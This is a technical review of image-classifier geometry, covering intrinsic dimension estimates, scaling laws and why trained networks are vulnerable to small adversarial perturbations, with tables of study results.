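Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the hypercube theorem's premise on three image datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one. The researchers shrank the original images to several sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but not the subject matter.

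For each class, they drew the smallest box that contained all its images, with sides along the principal components. They summarised its volume by the exponent

λ = −ln(volume)/n

The volume is then exp(−λn), and the typical side has length exp(−λ), which is 0.45 for λ = 0.80 and 0.054 for λ = 2.91.

| Collection | 32 pixels a side | 48 | 64 | 96 | All classes together, 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
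| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

The first four columns are averages over classes. A class that fits in such a box has a maximum density of at least exp(λn), so the hypercube bound guarantees something only if πγ exceeds λ, where γ is the mean squared change per pixel value. With λ = 0.80, the lowest average in the table, γ must exceed 0.80/π ≈ 0.255. Even painting the whole image mid-grey changes each value by at most 0.5, which makes γ at most 0.25. The attacks in the same study succeeded with γ below 0.001, and mostly near 0.0001 or lower. At γ = 0.0001, the bound guarantees nothing if λ exceeds 0.0003.

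The values of λ are rough. A color image 96 pixels a side has 27,648 dimensions, and a box of nonzero volume requires more images than that. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so the researchers made 100 altered versions of each by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering or compressing it, which gave about 30,000 images per class. With only about one image per dimension, the narrowest sides of the box come out too short.

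For independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, this effect raises λ by roughly 0.03 at 32 pixels a side and by 0.4 at 96. Altered copies of a few hundred photographs aren't independent, so the true effect could be larger.

The box also causes an error in the opposite direction, because much of it is empty. For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, the method would give a λ near −0.8 instead of 0. The positive values are therefore hard to explain as an artefact.

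The rise with resolution is less informative because neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are nearly equal, so the extra dimensions add very little variation. In the extreme case, copying each pixel into a block gives a volume of zero and an infinite λ without changing the picture. The last column of the table also shows that most of the localization is common to all classes. It reflects properties shared by the images in a collection, such as smoothness, and is weak evidence of whether the classes are far apart.

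Models that assign probabilities to images provide a separate check that needs no altered copies. *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that one of them, Flow++, needs an average of 3.08 bits per pixel value to encode CIFAR-10 images. An even spread over 256 levels would need 8 bits. The difference of 4.92 bits corresponds to a density of about exp(3.4n). No model can use fewer bits on average than the true distribution would, so the true maximum density must be at least that high. The hypercube bound guarantees nothing about any possible change for a class with this density, because γ would have to exceed 3.4/π, or about 1.1, and a mean squared change can't exceed 1 when all values lie between 0 and 1.

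For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same calculation gives 2.9 for images 32 pixels on a side and 3.0 for images 64 pixels on a side. This rise is much smaller than one would expect from the boxes.

The bound depends only on the maximum density, so a sharper version might still cover unusual images. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* that an image's probability varies significantly with its content. But to be covered at γ = 0.0001, an image would need a density under about exp(0.0003n), which is very far below the average.

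### Attacks at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked 192 trained networks, covering three image collections at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used four network designs, each with no defence, with adversarial training, or with one of two filters that clean the image first. The attack repeatedly adjusted an image in the direction that most increased the network's error and stopped at the first wrong answer. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had originally classified correctly.

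The table gives this figure for the most robust network at each resolution, nearly always one trained adversarially. It also gives the total Euclidean distance, √(n × mean squared change).

| Collection | Measure | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Mean squared change | 0.000667 | 0.000100 | 0.0000736 | 0.0000432 |
| VegSeed | Total distance | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | Mean squared change | 0.000315 | 0.000149 | 0.0000865 | 0.0000566 |
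| Food-30 | Total distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared change | 0.0000711 | 0.0000375 | 0.00000648 | 0.00000328 |
| ResynthDB | Total distance | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change fell about 6-fold for Food-30, 15-fold for VegSeed and 22-fold for ResynthDB. The total distance still rose in all three collections because the number of values grew 39-fold. If the classes had filled the cube evenly, a distance of 1 would have been enough at every resolution.

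The networks became easier to fool only in the sense that each pixel needed a smaller change. For Food-30, the typical change fell from 4.5 to 1.9 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. The distance to a successful attack grew 2.6-fold between these resolutions, but the distance between two given pictures grows about 6.25-fold, so the attack covered a smaller fraction of that distance. This is a reasonable meaning of "easier" if the concern is whether people notice the change.

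At 64 pixels, forcing a particular wrong answer took a mean squared change 3.5 to 3.8 times as large as forcing any wrong answer, averaged over the target classes. At 400 pixels the ratio was 2.3 for VegSeed, 2.6 for Food-30 and 3.9 for ResynthDB. The researchers consider the general decline consistent with their theorem on targeted attacks, in which the extra distance stays fixed as the dimension grows. But the extra distance rose from 0.8 to 1.2 for ResynthDB and from 1.7 to 3.2 for Food-30. The theorem's upper bound for 30 labels of equal volume is about 1.0.

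Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks. Higher resolution alone doesn't make the trend inevitable, because a classifier for 256-pixel images could average each 4 by 4 block of pixels and pass the result to the 64-pixel network. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so fooling this classifier takes at least as large a change per pixel as fooling the 64-pixel network. This classifier might be less accurate, since it ignores fine detail, and the study shrank its images by a slightly different method. But the best 256-pixel network for VegSeed failed at a ninth of the mean squared change that the 64-pixel network withstood, so training didn't find a more robust solution available at the higher resolution.

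## How many dimensions do real data have, and what does that number predict?

The most widely used estimates put common image collections at between 7 and 43 intrinsic dimensions, compared with hundreds or thousands of pixel values per image. These estimates are probably too low, and they describe the data only at a coarse scale. They give a rough idea of which collections need more training examples, but low dimension alone doesn't make a task learnable.

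Data can be high-dimensional and still occupy a volume so small that the hypercube theorem is uninformative. A box with sides of 0.45 in 3,072 dimensions has a volume below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but points in it can still vary in 3,072 independent ways.

### Two estimators

The participation ratio measures how evenly a dataset's variance spreads over perpendicular directions. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, then

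participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If D directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) notes that an extra direction with a tiny variance barely changes the ratio but raises an exact count by one. The ratio counts straight directions, so it is 2 for points on a circle, although their intrinsic dimension is 1. A curve that winds through 100 dimensions can have a ratio near 100.

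The two-nearest-neighbour method, or TwoNN, looks only at small neighbourhoods, so curvature matters less. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the data are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is that smaller ball's share of the volume, μ^(−d). So the share F(μ) of points for which r₂/r₁ is at most μ should be

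F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d), which gives d = −ln(1 − F(μ)) / ln μ

The estimate of d is the slope of the line through the origin that best fits a plot of −ln(1 − F(μ)) against ln μ. The local density of points cancels out.

With 2,500 points, the method estimated 2.01 dimensions for a rolled-up sheet and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces were joined. For a 20-dimensional distribution with extreme outliers, it estimated 6.05, which rose to 22.16 after Facco and colleagues dropped the 10% of points with the largest ratios.

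A related maximum-likelihood method uses each point's k nearest neighbours. If T_j is the distance to the j-th neighbour, the method averages ln(T_k/T_j) over the points and over j from 1 to k − 1, then takes the inverse as its estimate of the dimension.

### How noise, scale and sample size bias the estimates

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that noise with equal variance in every direction makes the participation ratio too high by pulling it towards the ambient dimension. Suppose data have variance 1 in each of 10 directions out of 3,072, and none in the rest. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 in every direction raises the ratio from 10 to 158. One remedy is to measure everything twice and combine the two measurements so that independent errors average out.

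Small samples make the ratio too low. Chun and colleagues derived an approximation for P inputs and Q measured coordinates, both drawn at random from much larger populations:

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true ratio)

If the true ratio is 50, 200 inputs and 100 coordinates give an estimate of about 29. The corrected estimator leaves out the products that pair an input or coordinate with itself. It recovered the true value of 50 from simulated data of this size.

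For TwoNN, sample size also determines the scale of the measurement, because neighbours get closer together as points are added. Facco and colleagues simulated 50,000 points on a plane, with slight noise in 20 directions. Samples of about 1,000 gave an estimate of 2, because the gaps between neighbours were much larger than the noise. Larger samples gave higher estimates. They therefore recommend looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant. For handwritten 2s from MNIST, that range was 300 to 500 images and the estimate was 13.4. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it more robust to noise and shows how the dimension changes with scale.

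High dimensions cause a more serious problem. If 10,000 points fill a 10-dimensional ball evenly, the point nearest the centre is typically at about 40% of the radius. In 128 dimensions it is at 93%, so there are no small neighbourhoods to examine. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) showed that nearest-neighbour methods underestimate the true dimension more severely as it rises.

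They also proved that a network layer with a finite Lipschitz constant can't increase the intrinsic dimension of its inputs, although published estimates usually rise over a network's early layers. The theorem concerns distances that shrink to zero, but at the distances in a real sample, a layer can stretch variation that was previously too small to notice. The rising estimates may therefore reflect a real change, but not a change in the mathematical dimension, which is zero for any finite set of points, including the set of all possible 8-bit images of a given size. A useful dimension estimate for images therefore always depends on the scale at which it is measured.

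### Estimates for images

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied the maximum-likelihood method to seven image collections and three other methods to four of them. Of those three, GeoMLE adds corrections for curvature and uneven density, and the graph method measures distances along chains of neighbouring images.

| Collection | Maximum likelihood, k = 3 | Maximum likelihood, k = 20 | TwoNN | GeoMLE | Graph distances |
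|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 7 | 13 | 15 | 25 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 19 | 7 | 21 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 23 | 9 | 93 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 26 | 11 | 96 | 7 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 26 | – | – | – |
| MS-COCO (scenes) | 22 | 36 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | 26 | 43 | – | – | – |

The methods disagree by up to a factor of 14, and TwoNN even ranks MNIST above CIFAR-10. Pope and colleagues preferred maximum likelihood because it did best on generated images whose dimension they could limit. They used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture, and fixed all but a few of those numbers. The images then can't have more dimensions than there are free numbers. These are the estimates from 10,000 pictures of one dog breed:

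| Free numbers | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

The estimates are reasonably accurate up to about 16 dimensions and then level off, so an estimate of 30 from a sample of this size could come from data with 50 dimensions or 128. This test can't establish how large the error is, because the count of free numbers is only an upper limit on the true dimension, and some of those numbers may barely affect the picture. In a clearer test, the researchers added noise with 2,560 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, and the estimates were between 136 and 197.

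Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, estimated intrinsic dimension using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Close to the data manifold, the model's corrections point towards it. Subtracting the number of independent directions among these corrections from the number of pixels gives the intrinsic dimension. For MNIST, the estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 120 for the digit 2, about nine times the nearest-neighbour estimate of 13 for 2s. Both estimates for 2s are well below the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so they support the claim that the data have low dimension. However, a bound that depends exponentially on the dimension would change enormously between 13 and 120.

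### One manifold or several?

Different kinds of image may also have different dimensions. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that images lie on several separate manifolds, roughly one per class. A continuous generator whose inputs come from a single connected region can't produce disconnected sets of images, so they trained a separate generator for each class and kept the total computation the same.

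On CIFAR-10, this improved the standard score for image quality from 146.7 to 133.3, where lower is better. Splitting the images at random worsened it to 154.7, so the extra weights weren't the cause. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, showed the same pattern. The results for house numbers were too noisy to show whether separate generators helped, and on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, they did worse. This is only indirect evidence of gaps between classes, because separate generators could also help if thin bridges connected the classes.

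The evidence that dimension varies is stronger. In every collection except the house numbers, estimates differed more between classes than between random samples of the same class. A single estimate for a whole collection can therefore mislead. In one experiment, combining two equally large sets of generated images, with estimated dimensions of 22 and 3, gave an estimate of 5.

### Does low dimension reduce the amount of data needed?

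In the worst case, the number of examples needed to learn a boundary between classes grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension and doesn't depend on the ambient dimension. Pope and colleagues tested both claims by training networks to distinguish generated images of two dog breeds. They generated the images from 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers, which set an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension. As that limit rose, the networks needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side made almost no difference. This is a weak test of ambient dimension, because enlarging an image copies its pixels and image networks are well suited to ignoring the copies.

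Real datasets mostly followed the same order, though the order sometimes changed when training sets were small. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 also increased the number of examples needed, but noise hides parts of the image as well as adding dimensions. Within CIFAR-100, Brown and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.25 between a class's estimated dimension and classifiers' accuracy on that class, so dimension accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy between classes.

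Low dimension alone can't explain why networks learn from so few images. The boundaries between classes must also be simple enough to infer from sparse examples. Halving each side of a 26-dimensional cube produces 67 million cells. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a network that learned each cell separately would have no examples for more than 99.9% of them.

Kiani and colleagues proved that learning can be hard even if the data lie on a one-dimensional curve. They limited how sharply the curve could bend by requiring a minimum reach, which is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the curve has a single nearest point on it. The curve still passes near exponentially many corners of the n-dimensional cube. The task is to compute a parity function, which indicates whether a hidden subset of the coordinates contains an even number of ones.

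The proof covers algorithms that learn from approximate averages over the data, an idealization that includes most gradient-based training. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries as n grows, if the reach grows more slowly than √n. In experiments with a reach of 0.5, networks learned the task only when n was small.

Learning is hard here because the curve is so long that no feasible sample comes close to most of it. Kiani and colleagues showed that copying the answer from the nearest sample works when a polynomial number of samples is enough to put one near almost every point of the manifold. Consistent with this, networks with inputs on a 10-dimensional sphere learned from 1,000 examples at every ambient dimension tested. Theorems that guarantee easy learning therefore need to bound the manifold's volume as well as its dimension. Kiani and colleagues suspect that real images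 fall between these two cases.

### Scaling exponents

A network's loss usually falls as a power of its number of weights, N, over a wide range of sizes. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that the data's intrinsic dimension determines the exponent. Their argument assumes that a network divides a d-dimensional manifold into cells of side s and fits a linear function in each.

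1. Covering the manifold takes about s^(−d) cells, so N is proportional to s^(−d).
2. A linear fit to a smooth function misses by an amount proportional to s².
3. Squared error is therefore proportional to s⁴, which is N^(−4/d).

The loss then falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of weights and α = 4/d. Halving the loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many weights, which is 4 times as many for d = 8 and about 10,000 times for d = 53. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, falls with the same exponent after subtracting a constant that no model can remove.

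Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training networks to imitate other networks that had random weights and between 2 and 19 inputs. They estimated d from the last hidden layer, where a network should keep only the variation that matters for its task. The estimates closely matched 4/α. As the theory also predicted, when the target was a sum of two functions with 3 and 6 separate inputs, the exponent depended on the 6-input function rather than on all 9 inputs. The estimate also matched for a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, but results on three other image datasets were less clear.

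For language models, the exponent α known at the time was 0.076, so 4/α was about 53, but the measured dimension d of GPT-2's final layer was at least 90. The theory allows this because a function with special structure can be easier to fit than the general case, so 4/d is only a lower limit on α. This makes the theory hard to refute, since only an exponent below 4/d would contradict it. Even that result could come from underestimating d, which makes 4/d too large.

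Later data weakened the match further. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted language-model losses with a separate term for the loss that no model can remove, and found an exponent of 0.34 for model size. That exponent makes 4/α about 12, far below 90. The inequality still holds, but it gives very little information about how quickly language models improve. The equality has good support only for artificial tasks with few inputs and for one small image classifier.

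### Do nearest neighbours become meaningless?

Beyer and colleagues (1999) proved that if the spread of distances shrinks relative to their average as the dimension d grows, the nearest and farthest points are at almost the same distance from a given point. Independent coordinates meet this condition, because the average squared distance grows like d and the standard deviation like √d. Among 10,000 random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube, the farthest from a typical point is about 8% farther away than the nearest.

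Distances to neighbours vary more when data have low intrinsic dimension. If the number of neighbours within distance r grows like r^d, the 10,000th neighbour is about 10,000^(1/d) times as far away as the nearest. That factor is 2.0 for d = 13, 1.4 for d = 26 and 1.003 for d = 3,072. Schulte and Rügamer found that distances between neighbours changed from layer to layer in language models even though every layer had 4,096 coordinates, so the ambient dimension couldn't have caused the changes.

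Clustered data can also violate the condition. If two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions have variance 1 in every direction and centres that differ by 1 in each coordinate, two points in the same cluster are about √(2d) apart, and points in different clusters about √(3d). As d grows, the ratio of these distances stays at 1.22 while their random variation becomes relatively smaller, so a point's nearest neighbour comes from the same cluster more reliably. The members of a cluster are still almost equally far from the point, so ranking them by distance means little.

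In high dimensions, a few points, called hubs, also become the nearest neighbour of many others. In a Gaussian cloud, a point slightly closer to the centre than usual is slightly closer to every other point, and when all distances are nearly equal, this small difference affects which point is nearest. With 10,000 points and a very large d, a point whose squared length is two standard deviations below average is expected to be the nearest neighbour of about 8 others, compared with 0.03 for a point of average length. This effect again requires many *intrinsic* dimensions, because embedding the same cloud in a larger space leaves every distance unchanged.

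### Do networks always extrapolate?

The convex hull of a training set is the set of all weighted averages of its points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that in high dimensions new data almost never fall inside the hull, so networks nearly always extrapolate, in the sense of making predictions outside it.

If n training points and a new point are drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the largest projection of the training points onto the new point's direction is at most about √(2 ln n). The new point lies about √d along that direction. If √d is larger, a hyperplane separates the new point from all the training data. In 3,072 dimensions, this holds until n is about e^(d/2), or 10⁶⁶⁷.

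New points can fall outside the convex hull of the training data even when the data have low intrinsic dimension, because the hull depends on how many linear dimensions the data span. For example, every new point on a circle lies outside the hull of the training points, even if there are a million of them. But a smooth function on the circle is still easy to predict, because some training point is always very close.

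Prediction can be easy outside the hull, even when no training point is close. If the correct answer is a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian inputs, without noise, then 100 training examples are enough to determine the weights. Predictions are then exact everywhere, although nearly every new point lies outside the hull. Conversely, a function that oscillates rapidly between training points is unpredictable even inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that hull membership is a poor guide to generalization.

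### Why can unfamiliar images get a higher likelihood?

A generative model assigns a probability density, or likelihood, to every possible image. Unfamiliar images can get higher likelihoods than images like those the model was trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and that models trained on Fashion-MNIST gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to Fashion-MNIST images.

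One explanation uses the typical set, the region that contains nearly all of a distribution's samples. In a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical sample, but samples almost never fall near the centre because that region has so little volume. Images of house numbers could similarly lie in a region where the density is high but the total probability is negligible. A detector based on this idea flags images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

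Intrinsic dimension gives a more specific explanation of where such regions come from. Suppose a model spreads probability around a d-dimensional sheet in D-dimensional space, with a small thickness σ in the remaining directions. The density is then roughly proportional to σ^(d−D). Brown and colleagues note that a model's likelihood can grow without limit at this rate as σ shrinks. With σ = 0.01, a sheet with 10 fewer dimensions than another has a density 10²⁰ times as high. Even if the model gives the lower-dimensional sheet only a billionth of the total probability, its density is 10¹¹ times as high.

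This predicts that collections of lower dimension should get higher likelihoods. Pope and colleagues estimate that house numbers have fewer dimensions than CIFAR-10, and Kiani and colleagues estimate that every class of digits has fewer than any class of Fashion-MNIST. Models trained on house numbers also don't show the reverse effect of assigning higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. The typical-set argument alone doesn't predict which collection should get the higher likelihoods.

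Low contrast could produce the same pattern without any difference in dimension. Under a Gaussian model, halving an image's deviation from the average in every direction multiplies its density by e^(0.375d). House-number images vary less around their average than CIFAR-10 images do, so matching the two collections for contrast would better test the intrinsic-dimension explanation.

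## Why are trained networks easy to fool if geometry does not force it?

Natural images don't force classifiers to be fragile, so the causes must lie in the networks and their training, and several seem to act together. After ordinary training, a network's output still changes steeply along many directions in which real images barely vary, and an attacker can combine tiny changes along all of them. Some of these directions carry real information about the class, while the network happens to be sensitive to others because of its random starting weights.

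### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x, a weighted sum of its d coordinates, and chooses a class by the sign of the score. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. Every term then pushes the same way, and the change δ raises the score by

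w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = εmd

where m is the average size of a weight. No coordinate changes by more than ε, but the effect grows with d.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this growth from d to √d, because m shrinks as d grows. Networks usually start from random weights with a variance of order 1/d, which keeps scores in the same range for any number of inputs. With variance 1/d, m is about 0.8/√d and the score changes by about 0.8ε√d. For a 32 by 32 colour image and an ε of 8 pixel steps out of 255, the score changes by about 1.4. If the pixel values have a root-mean-square size of 0.5, the score of the unaltered image is typically about 0.5. Changing each pixel value by the same ε but with random signs would alter the score by about 0.03.

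In a network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the role of w. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by ε, using the sign of its gradient as the direction. On MNIST, with ε equal to a quarter of the pixel range, this single step produced error rates of 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a neural network.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d growth holds at random starting weights for most standard designs of ReLU network, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. To test whether the growth persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of weights at each size. The total size of the gradient still grew as √d, and the networks became easier to fool, while their accuracy stayed the same. Averaging the copies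 would have undone the enlargement, so the growth must have come from the networks. Strong adversarial training removed the dependence on image size, at about the strength where it began to reduce accuracy. In the resolution study of real photographs, networks also became easier to fool per pixel, but by less than √d growth would predict.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that an unaltered image's score can grow with the number of pixels as fast as the attacker's effect on that score. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of images, and fooling them took equally visible changes. They also made a task in which the left half of each image was noise and the right half was black for one class and white for the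 other. A linear classifier learned to use only the right half, so an attacker had to turn that half grey, which is a real change to the image.

These results are consistent if fragility depends on how the weights relate to the images. The score and the attacker's effect grow together as the dimension increases when the weights match the pattern that separates the classes, but with random-sign weights the terms of w·x mostly cancel while the attacker's terms all add up. Accumulation therefore makes a network fragile only if much of the structure in its gradients doesn't match real images, and it doesn't explain why trained networks have such gradients.

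*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the premise of linearity. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. The line from an image to its adversarial example crossed many regions, more than a line in a random direction did. This rules out exact linearity, but the accumulation argument needs only a roughly constant gradient, and the gradient can change slightly at hundreds of borders without changing much overall. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the gradient predicted almost exactly how often attacks succeeded, even for attacks that took many steps.

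### Random noise rarely finds the errors

Networks that fail under tiny, deliberately chosen changes often tolerate much larger random ones. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance D from an image, so the shortest successful attack has length D. Random noise of length r spreads over all d dimensions, so its component towards the boundary is typically about r/√d. For that typical component to equal D, the noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest attack, or 55 times in 3,072 dimensions. At that length, about 16% of noisy copies cross the boundary. For 1% to cross, the noise must be about 24 times as long as the shortest attack.

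*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* compares this prediction with trained networks. For each image, the researchers found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, calculated how far away a flat boundary would have to be to produce that error rate, and searched for the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the nearest error was close to the predicted distance. An adversarially trained network departed most from the prediction, with errors farther away than predicted. For one ImageNet photograph, noise of length 31 produced a particular wrong label in 0.1% of copies. The flat-boundary formula put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

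An attacker can fool a network using only a small share of the possible directions. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) restricted the attacker to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. Projecting the shortest path to a flat boundary onto this subspace leaves about √(m/d) of its length, so an attack within the subspace has to be about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted attack. They proved that this also holds approximately for boundaries that curve gently enough. In tests on four combinations of network and dataset, the average ratio of the two attack lengths was within 10% of the prediction, even when m was a hundredth of d. A random subspace with 1% of the dimensions is therefore enough to fool these networks with a change about ten times the minimum.

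Measurements by Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, agree less well with a flat boundary. They proved that if a flat boundary lies at distance ε in n dimensions, a random change drawn from a ball of radius δ crosses it with probability at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

They then trained networks to separate pairs of classes, found an attack on each image, and tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as long as the attack. Under the formula, at most about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images should fail at least once, but about 41% did. For Fashion-MNIST, which has 784 dimensions, a flat boundary would produce failures for about 99% of the images, but 57% failed.

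The CIFAR-10 result would make sense if the attacks had missed closer errors. A boundary at about 60% of the measured distance would be enough to explain it. Curved boundaries could explain the Fashion-MNIST result. The factor of √d seems to be a good estimate of the gap between random and chosen changes, but not an exact one.

The gap also explains why training on random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random changes of the same size per pixel as the attack's. The error rate under attack stayed between 86% and 90%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. In 784 dimensions, a chosen change can move a linear score up to 28 times as far as a random change of the same size per pixel, so training on noise prepared the networks only for much weaker attacks. This does not explain why D is small.

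### Networks with random weights

An untrained network with random weights is usually fragile. If a d-dimensional input has length √d and the weights of a linear score have variance 1/d, the score and its slope are both about 1. Moving the input a distance of about 1 can then reverse the score's sign. This distance is about 1/√d of the input's length, or 1.8% in 3,072 dimensions.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved this, up to logarithmic factors, for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that the score of a typical input is small and that its slope stays above a constant throughout a ball around the input, so moving the input along the slope reverses the score's sign before the input leaves the ball. The theorem requires no assumption about how the inputs are distributed,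 so it covers tasks for which a robust classifier exists.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for two-layer networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended it to any fixed depth. The latter proof shows that the gradient barely changes near a typical input, even though a ReLU network's gradient can change abruptly. If the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network computes nearly the same value for every input, and small changes to the input no longer reverse the output's sign.

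The proof for fixed depth applies only to enormously wide networks. It requires the narrowest layer, counting the input, to have more than (Cℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even with one hidden layer and C = 1, a network needs at least about 10⁷⁸⁰ units per layer to satisfy this. For deep networks of ordinary width, the evidence is experimental.

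Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear for the same reason. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, with each image scaled to length 28. Changing an image by a few units was enough to fool the networks in most cases, which is close to the distance of about 1 expected for random weights. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) proved that networks remain easy to fool under "lazy" training, where a very wide network learns while its weights barely move. The weights of practical networks often move much further, so the theorems apply to them only to the extent that the initial randomness survives.

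### Directions that the data don't constrain

Some of that randomness survives training whenever the training inputs don't span the whole input space. Suppose they all lie in a flat subspace. The gradient for a first-layer unit's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace too. Gradient descent therefore never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace, and the network's response to input changes in those perpendicular directions still depends on the random starting values.

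Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that two-layer ReLU networks are fragile in these unused directions, and that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights can make them more robust there. In deep networks, starting weights can only be reduced so far, because very small ones would extinguish the signal before it reached the output, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note.

Real images vary very little in many directions, although they don't lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace. Tanay and Griffin showed how a linear boundary can therefore lie close to the data without misclassifying it. Suppose two classes lie at +1 and −1 along a direction u and don't vary along a perpendicular direction v. A boundary through their midpoint, perpendicular to cos θ·u + sin θ·v, classifies every point correctly for any θ below 90 degrees, but it is only cos θ away from the data. At 89 degrees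 the distance is 0.017, compared with 1 at 0 degrees. In their experiments on linear classifiers, weaker penalties on large weights made the boundary tilt more.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) studied the effect of codimension, the ambient dimension minus the dimension of the data manifold. They trained networks to separate two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, densely sampled and placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The best possible boundary is 1 away from both circles, but the networks became easier to fool as the codimension grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier correctly classified nearly all of the adversarial examples made for these networks, so the extra dimensions don't make every classifier fragile.

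Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report that at codimension 500, 93% of the attacks pointed within 10 degrees of the directions perpendicular to the circle. This is weak evidence that attacks favor those directions. Only one of the 501 dimensions runs along the circle at any point, so more than 99.9% of random directions would fall within 10 degrees of perpendicular too.

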